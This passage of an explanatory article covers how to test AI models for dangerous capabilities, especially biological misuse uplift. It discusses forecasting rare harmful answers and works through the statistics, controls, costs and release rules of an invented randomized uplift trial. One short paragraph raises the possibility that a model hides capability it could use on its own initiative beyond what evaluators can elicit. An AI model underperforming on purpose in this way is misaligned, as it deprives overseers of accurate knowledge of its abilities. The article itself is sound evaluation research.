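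Evaluators can also extrapolate from a small set of queries to a much larger one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Anthropic, estimated the probability that each test query would produce a harmful answer. It transformed the ten highest probabilities, fitted a line to them, and extended the line to predict the highest probability in a much larger set. When the study used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

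That is good enough to warn a developer of later problems, but not to pass a model. In one set of forecasts of the most dangerous query, the method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, whereas an upper confidence bound should be too low only 2.5% or 5% of the time. The forecasts also assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries, and attackers have no reason to limit themselves to that source. A developer could use such a forecast to decide where to test more, or treat a high one as grounds for calling the result inconclusive.

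### Is a capability a rate?

All of these methods treat a capability as a success rate. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that a success rate can't set an upper limit on what a model can do because, although one success proves an ability, any number of failures may only show that the evaluators used the model badly. They cite a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software vulnerabilities. With better tools, the same model exploited 71% on its first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

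More runs with the first setup would not have revealed this, so evaluators also need the positive controls described earlier.

Barnett and Thiergart are right that testing cannot show that a model can never do something. Ye reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. If a model has solved 4 of 40 tasks at least once, evaluators know that it can solve at least 10% of them. They have no useful upper limit on the share it could ever solve, because it may have a tiny chance of solving each of the other 36. So if a threshold forbids any ability to do a task, a model fails after a single genuine success, even though its success rate could still be below 5%.

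A claim about a limited number of attempts is easier to defend. Attackers can try more than once, and with a 5% success rate they would have about an even chance of succeeding within 14 independent attempts. Suppose evaluators want the chance of any success in K attempts to be below c. With no successes in testing, they need

n ≥ K × ln(α) / ln(1 − c)

For c = 10%, this is about 28 clean test runs for every attempt an attacker might make. Ten attempts require 285 runs, and 1,000 attempts require more than 28,000. The bound is therefore more practical for biological attacks, where each attempt takes months and scarce materials, than for hacking, where software can try thousands of times and check the result. *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds* (Duvenaud, 2024) describes related work with a team at Anthropic. They measured single interactions, simulated the hundreds of thousands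 that might occur in a year, and worked back to a threshold.

Attackers also choose what to attempt. A model with an average success rate of 2% over 40 tasks might fail 39 of them every time and solve the last one 80% of the time. If each task is a separate route to serious harm, an attacker will pick the last one, and the average is irrelevant. In that case, evaluators should apply the margin to every task, which requires repeated runs of each, even though such runs add little to an estimate for hacking in general. With 59 runs on each of the 40 tasks, or 2,360 in total, the false-pass rate stays at 5%, but false alarms become common. A model with a 0.1% success rate on each task would complete all 2,360 runs without a success only 9% of the time, so a practical version would need more runs per task and would have to allow a few successes on each.

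Even a pass on every task gives no evidence about a route that nobody included. Benchmark tasks are the ones evaluators thought of and could build, not a random sample of threats. Duvenaud adds that a task's difficulty can depend on arbitrary details. For example, misleading someone is easy if they trust the model and hard if they are an expert, and it isn't clear which a real attacker would face. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski) studies when a limited set of tests can support a claim about a family of tasks, and finds that the number required depends on how much the test environments differ. That number could be manageable for a well-defined family, such as attacks on one type of software flaw. But nobody can list all the tasks that fall under "biological weapons", so experts have to argue that the chosen tasks are at least as easy for the model as the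 routes left out.

Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluations could in principle rule out misuse of an existing model, if evaluators are better than attackers at getting dangerous help from it. Evaluators have some advantages, such as access to versions without safety training and the ability to train the model further on the task. These advantages matter less if attackers can download the model, or if the attackers are a government with skilled staff and a large budget. A defensible pass would specify which kind of attacker, how many attempts and which routes it covers.

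How close the model is to the threshold also matters. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, considers an argument from inability good enough for sufficiently weak systems, but has less confidence in it as results approach the threshold. Two models can both have a success rate of zero on a task when one completes every step but the last and the other makes no progress on any step. A small improvement might be enough to make the first model dangerous, while better prompting would have to improve the second a great deal.

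Barnett and Thiergart think the argument fails even in principle for harm that a model might cause on its own initiative. In that case, evaluators have to elicit more capability from the model than it could elicit from itself, and they have no independent way to check that they have done so.

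## A pass rule for an uplift trial, worked through

An uplift trial takes more planning than a test of a model alone because it also depends on people. The example trial here and its results are invented, but the trial borrows from one that Active Site ran in a laboratory in 2025, in which about 7% of novices succeeded with only the internet. In the example, a developer wants to release a new model without extra biological safeguards and has to show that the model gives novices little help.

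### The claim, the people and their tools

The protocol begins with the claim that the developer hopes to publish. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* has a template for such claims that covers the population, the type of AI access, the estimated change with its interval, the comparison and the length of the study. Here, a pass would mean that among adults with little laboratory experience, eight weeks of access to this model raised the share who completed the task by less than 10 percentage points, compared with internet search without AI. The claim doesn't cover experts, other tasks or later models.

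Participants may have at most two weeks of hands-on laboratory experience, the limit that Hong and colleagues used. The protocol also needs a minimum level of biology knowledge, because people with none may fail regardless of the help they get.

When Reflection AI tested Beam, it recruited 20 people without a scientific education and gave them five hours to write a plan for recreating a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero, and one Kimi user earned about 85% of that group's points. Reflection AI concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift. The trial can't support that conclusion, because it had no group without a model and almost everyone scored zero.

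Gupta and colleagues required their biology participants to have passed at least one relevant college course but not to have finished a degree in the subject. The invented trial uses the same minimum.

People in the baseline arm can use the ordinary internet, but software on their devices and on the network blocks AI tools, including AI summaries in search results. Hong and colleagues did this and also made discussion forums read-only. In their exit survey, four of the 76 people in the internet group reported using AI, and only occasionally.

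The model arm gets the same internet access plus one fixed version of the model, with its refusals removed. In Active Site's trial, participants could use any model from three companies and received two new ones partway through, so its result applies to a changing mix of models. All participants in that trial had four hours of training in using language models before randomisation, but 40% of those given models never uploaded an image for the model to examine. The invented trial gives everyone two days of training and randomises only those who pass a practical test.

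### Outcome, margin and positive control

A participant succeeds by completing a harmless sequence of laboratory tasks within eight weeks. Graders don't know which group a sample came from. Staff record each step and keep all conversations with the model, because the final result alone doesn't show why someone failed.

A reanalysis of the Active Site data shows how much these records can matter. Many of the failures in the DNA assembly task may have come from bad advice rather than a lack of manual skill. The requests for materials had suggested a lack of skill, because 56 of the 60 people with models who made requests had asked for the right DNA pieces, but only 12 succeeded. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked the laboratory notebooks and found that many had requested wrong pieces as well. Only 33 used the right ones in their last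 attempt, and 29 of those also used the right method. Success among those 29 was 41%.

This example uses a margin of 10 percentage points, assumed to come from an earlier estimate of harm. With a 7% baseline, that margin allows the success rate to rise to 17%, or about 2.4 times the baseline. If fewer than 4% of the baseline arm succeed, the same margin would allow the rate to more than triple, so the evaluators will publish the interval but not declare a pass.

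A third group of 80 people, the positive control, works with an expert tutor instead of the model. The tutor should fail the rule that the model has to pass, so the whole 95% interval for the tutor's uplift must lie above 10 points. If the tutor really adds 30 points, this will happen about 95% of the time.

The main analysis includes everyone the researchers randomised and counts people who leave as failures. This choice can change the result. In Active Site's cell-growing task, the models' observed uplift was 13.6 points among all participants but 17.2 points among those who attended nearly every session.

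Some people in the model arm may not use the model, so the evaluators also correct the upper confidence bound by dividing it by the difference between the two arms' rates of model use. The model passes only if both the original and corrected bounds are below 10 points.

The false-pass rate is 2.5%, which corresponds to a 95% interval. The evaluators will register the whole plan with an outside body before recruitment and run one main analysis at the end of the trial.

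### How many people the trial needs

For a comparison of two equal groups, the number of people in each is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (M − δ)²

Here p₀ is the success rate without the model, p₁ is the rate with it, δ is the true uplift (p₁ − p₀) and M is the margin. The value of z₁ is 1.96 for a 2.5% false-pass rate, and z₂ is 1.28 for a 90% chance that the model passes. The numerator measures how much the results can vary by chance. The denominator is the square of the distance between the true uplift and the margin, so halving that distance requires about four times as many people.

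If the model adds nothing and the margin is 10 points, n is 10.51 × 0.1302 / 0.01, or about 137 per group. The table gives n for other cases, all with a 7% baseline.

| True uplift | 15-point margin | 10-point margin | 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 61 | 137 | 548 |
| 3 points | 114 | 333 | 4,075 |
| 5 points | 180 | 718 | No number is enough |

Free online tools such as Sealed Envelope's *Power (sample size) calculators* do this kind of calculation.

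If a developer assumed zero uplift and recruited 137 people per group, a model that adds 3 points would pass only about 55% of the time, even though 3 points is well within the margin. Zero is an optimistic assumption for a newer model, because Active Site's participants seemed to get some help from the 2025 models. The invented trial therefore has 350 people in each main group and 780 in total, including the tutor group.

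The required sample size also depends on the baseline success rate. Low success rates left Active Site's superiority trial short of power, but they make it easier to pass a non-inferiority comparison with a margin in percentage points. At the 18.8% baseline that Hong and colleagues had planned for, a trial of a model that adds nothing needs about 321 people per group to have a 90% chance of passing. At 7%, it needs only 137, because rates near zero vary less. A task that is too hard for everyone would therefore produce a narrow interval and an easy pass, unless the protocol sets a minimum baseline and includes a positive control.

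### Intervals for small counts

The normal approximation behind the formula is good enough for planning, but it is as unreliable for small counts here as in tests of a model alone. Suppose a trial has 30 people per group and nobody succeeds in either. The normal approximation gives an interval from 0 to 0, so the model would pass with any margin. Newcombe's method, which is better, gives an interval from about −11 to +11 points, which is inconclusive with a 10-point margin.

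Newcombe's method calculates a Wilson interval for each group, then combines the two into an interval for the difference. Unlike the normal approximation, a Wilson interval has a sensible width even when the observed rate is zero. Hong and colleagues also had to change methods because of small counts, replacing their registered test, which used the normal approximation, with Fisher's exact test. They made the change before they learned who was in which group.

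With 350 people per arm, the invented trial should have about 25 successes in the baseline arm, and the two kinds of interval will be similar. The protocol still specifies Newcombe's method in case the counts are lower than expected. Newcombe's method doesn't guarantee a false-pass rate of exactly 2.5%, so the evaluators should simulate the trial beforehand to check how close it comes.

### What each verdict triggers

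The evaluators can work out before the trial which results lead to which verdict. This table assumes that 25 of the 350 people in the baseline arm succeed.

| Verdict | Successes in the model arm | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 44 or fewer | The developer may release this version without the extra safeguards, until the pass expires |
| Inconclusive | 45 to 78 | The safeguards stay on |
| Fail | 79 or more | The safeguards stay on, and the developer strengthens them or changes the model before testing again |
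| Void | Any number, if the tutor's interval is not wholly above 10 points | The safeguards stay on, and the evaluators repair the trial before repeating it |

The inconclusive range is wide. The observed uplift is 5.4 points with 44 successes and 15.4 points with 79. A developer that wants a good chance of passing therefore needs a model whose true uplift is well below the margin, or a larger trial.

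A second trial of the same version might be worthwhile after an inconclusive result, but this plan uses the whole 2.5% on one trial. A developer that wants the option of a second should divide the 2.5% between the two in the original plan.

Gupta and colleagues report that after a model crossed their limits for radiological weapons, the developer added training data aimed at the problem and updated its content filters. In a follow-up test, the model no longer exceeded the limits. This sequence is sensible, but the retest needs as much care as the first trial. Under their rule, uplift counts as material only if it is at least 10% of a measure's range and statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction. It must meet both conditions for plans written from scratch and for revisions of existing plans. A small retest could easily miss real uplift under that rule, whereas it would probably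 be inconclusive under the non-inferiority rule.

### Three invented results

| | First result | Second result | Third result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline successes (of 350) | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Model successes (of 350) | 32 | 49 | 26 |
| Tutor successes (of 80) | 30 | 30 | 7 |
| Model's uplift in points (95% interval) | 2.0 (−2.1 to 6.1) | 6.9 (2.3 to 11.5) | 0.3 (−3.7 to 4.2) |
| Tutor's uplift in points (95% interval) | 30.4 (20.0 to 41.5) | 30.4 (20.0 to 41.5) | 1.6 (−3.9 to 10.1) |
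| Verdict | Pass | Inconclusive | Void |

The first model passes, though it may still help people a little. Its upper bound is 6.1 points, and the tutor's interval is entirely above 10, so the trial could detect help. If 97% of the model arm and 1% of the baseline arm used a model, the corrected bound is 6.1 / 0.96, or about 6.4 points.

The second model nearly doubled the success rate. The increase would be significant in an ordinary test, but the verdict here is inconclusive because the true uplift could be above or below 10 points. With the same success rates in groups of 800, the model would pass. Anyone who objects to passing a model that nearly doubles novices' success would need to object to the margin before the trial, because the verdict depends on how the uplift compares with that margin.

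The third model has the lowest upper bound and would look safest in a trial without a tutor group, but an expert tutor also made almost no difference. Eight weeks may have been too short, or a faulty batch of materials may have ruined most attempts. The evaluators can investigate, but they can't turn the result into a pass by deciding afterwards that the tutor was bad.

### Cost and time

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, according to a METR post by Luca Righetti, who helped run it. At that average, a trial with 780 people would cost about $9.7 million. The real figure might be lower because most of the Active Site trial's costs were fixed, though expert tutors would add to it.

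Righetti thinks money is less of an obstacle than finding people who can run such a trial. Four people worked on Active Site's trial for more than a year, and had to design and pilot the tasks, obtain ethics approval and recruit participants. Righetti expects later trials to be quicker to prepare. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience of uplift trials for *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*. They describe shared libraries of standard tasks as one emerging solution, which would save each team from designing its own.

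Recruitment on this scale looks possible. Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people and obtained usable attack plans from 527. But their participants only had to write plans, whereas Active Site's worked in a laboratory for eight weeks. Active Site fitted 153 people into one laboratory by using morning and afternoon shifts. At that capacity, 780 people would take about five rounds of eight weeks, or 40 weeks. Each round would need its own random assignment to all three groups, so that changes over the year affected the groups equally.

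Developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Even Active Site's smaller trial could not fit into that gap, and four new leading models appeared while it ran. Its laboratory work ended in August 2025, and the paper is dated February 2026. A developer that waited for a full trial of each model would often be testing a product it had already replaced.

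### Periodic trials that check faster tests

Righetti therefore proposes large trials about every six months, separate from the release schedule. Developers would keep using benchmarks for each release, and the trials would show how far to trust those benchmarks. The trials are necessary because benchmark scores alone can mislead. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, yet the 2025 models did not significantly increase the number of novices who finished Active Site's core tasks.

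Suppose the first model in the invented example passes a spring trial, and the evaluators record its scores on several faster tests. A summer model that scores no higher on any of these tests is covered by the same pass. One that scores higher on any test gets the extra safeguards until the autumn trial, which checks whether its higher scores meant more uplift. This works only if the tests can still distinguish better models from worse ones. If the spring model already scores close to the maximum, a far more capable successor could be covered by its pass.

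Vaccaro and colleagues suggest going further and using a regression to predict uplift from benchmark scores. Developers would then run human trials only as spot checks, or when the predicted uplift was above a set limit. This would be very useful if it worked, but there is little data to fit the regression. Two trials a year with three models each would give six results a year, and a regression on three benchmarks would use them to estimate four unknowns, including the constant. The models that matter most would also be more capable than any in the data. For now, such a forecast could justify adding safeguards or starting a trial early, but not a pass.

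Evaluators could also run a quick check using the records of old trials, by giving each new model the questions that participants asked at the points where they went wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes that held back Active Site's participants. If a new model answers those questions correctly, the old trial probably understates its uplift, and the pass should expire. The check can't measure the new uplift, because people who got better answers would have asked different questions afterward.

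Testing several models in one trial would also save money. Three separate trials of the invented design would need 2,340 people, while one trial with three model groups, a shared baseline group and a shared tutor group would need 1,480. A cheaper option is to let one group use all three models, as Active Site did. If people who can choose among the models get less than 10 points of uplift, each model alone probably gives less than that too, unless having a choice led people to use the weaker ones. But a fail would not show which model was responsible.

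### Releases that can't be undone

Righetti limits his proposal to releases that a developer can reverse to a meaningful degree. A company that runs a model on its own servers can tighten safeguards after a bad result. He thinks a few months at higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely, but not if the stakes are too high or the next trial is too far away.

This condition excludes open-weight models such as Beam, because nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded. When Reflection AI released Beam, its only evidence from human participants was a 20-person planning study. The company says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models. Under Righetti's condition, a developer of open-weight models would need the trial result before release. Releasing a hosted model is not fully reversible either, because people keep what they have already learned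 even if tighter safeguards stop new requests.

The proposal also fails if the safeguards don't exist when the result arrives. Righetti notes that recent filters for dangerous questions probably took months to develop, so he recommends building and testing filters before a trial shows they are needed. This also gives developers time to reduce the number of legitimate questions the filters block. For cases where six months is too long to wait, he suggests a continuous trial that keeps recruiting people and tests new models as they appear.

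### When no feasible trial can pass

Some acceptable models will be too close to the margin for any realistic trial to pass them reliably. With a 7% baseline and a 10-point margin, a trial would need about 2,170 people per group to have a 90% chance of passing a model that adds 7 points. With 350 per group, the model would pass only about a quarter of the time.

The default should be to release such a model with the safeguards on. The filters block some legitimate questions from biologists, but a developer can give vetted researchers fuller access. It can also release the model in stages, starting with institutions it knows and widening access as evidence accumulates. If an outside body agreed beforehand that vetting justified a 15-point margin for the first stage, a trial of a model that adds 3 points would need 114 people per group instead of 333.

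Other evidence can help if the plan specifies in advance how it will be used. The evaluators could register a separate pass rule for a computer-based task that takes hours instead of weeks, or for one laboratory step at which more people succeed. Each would support a narrower claim than the main trial. If the evaluators turn to this evidence only after a disappointing result in the main trial, they will be choosing their test based on the results.

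A developer might reasonably question paying for a trial that its best model will probably not pass. Righetti himself wants researchers to spend less time proving that today's models are safe and more on learning how to tell when future models are dangerous. If the safeguards will stay on whatever the result, a 780-person trial aimed at a pass is poor value. A smaller trial could still show roughly how much help attackers would get if the safeguards failed, and so how much to spend on making them reliable. The full trial makes more sense if the developer wants to loosen the model's safeguards or publish its weights.
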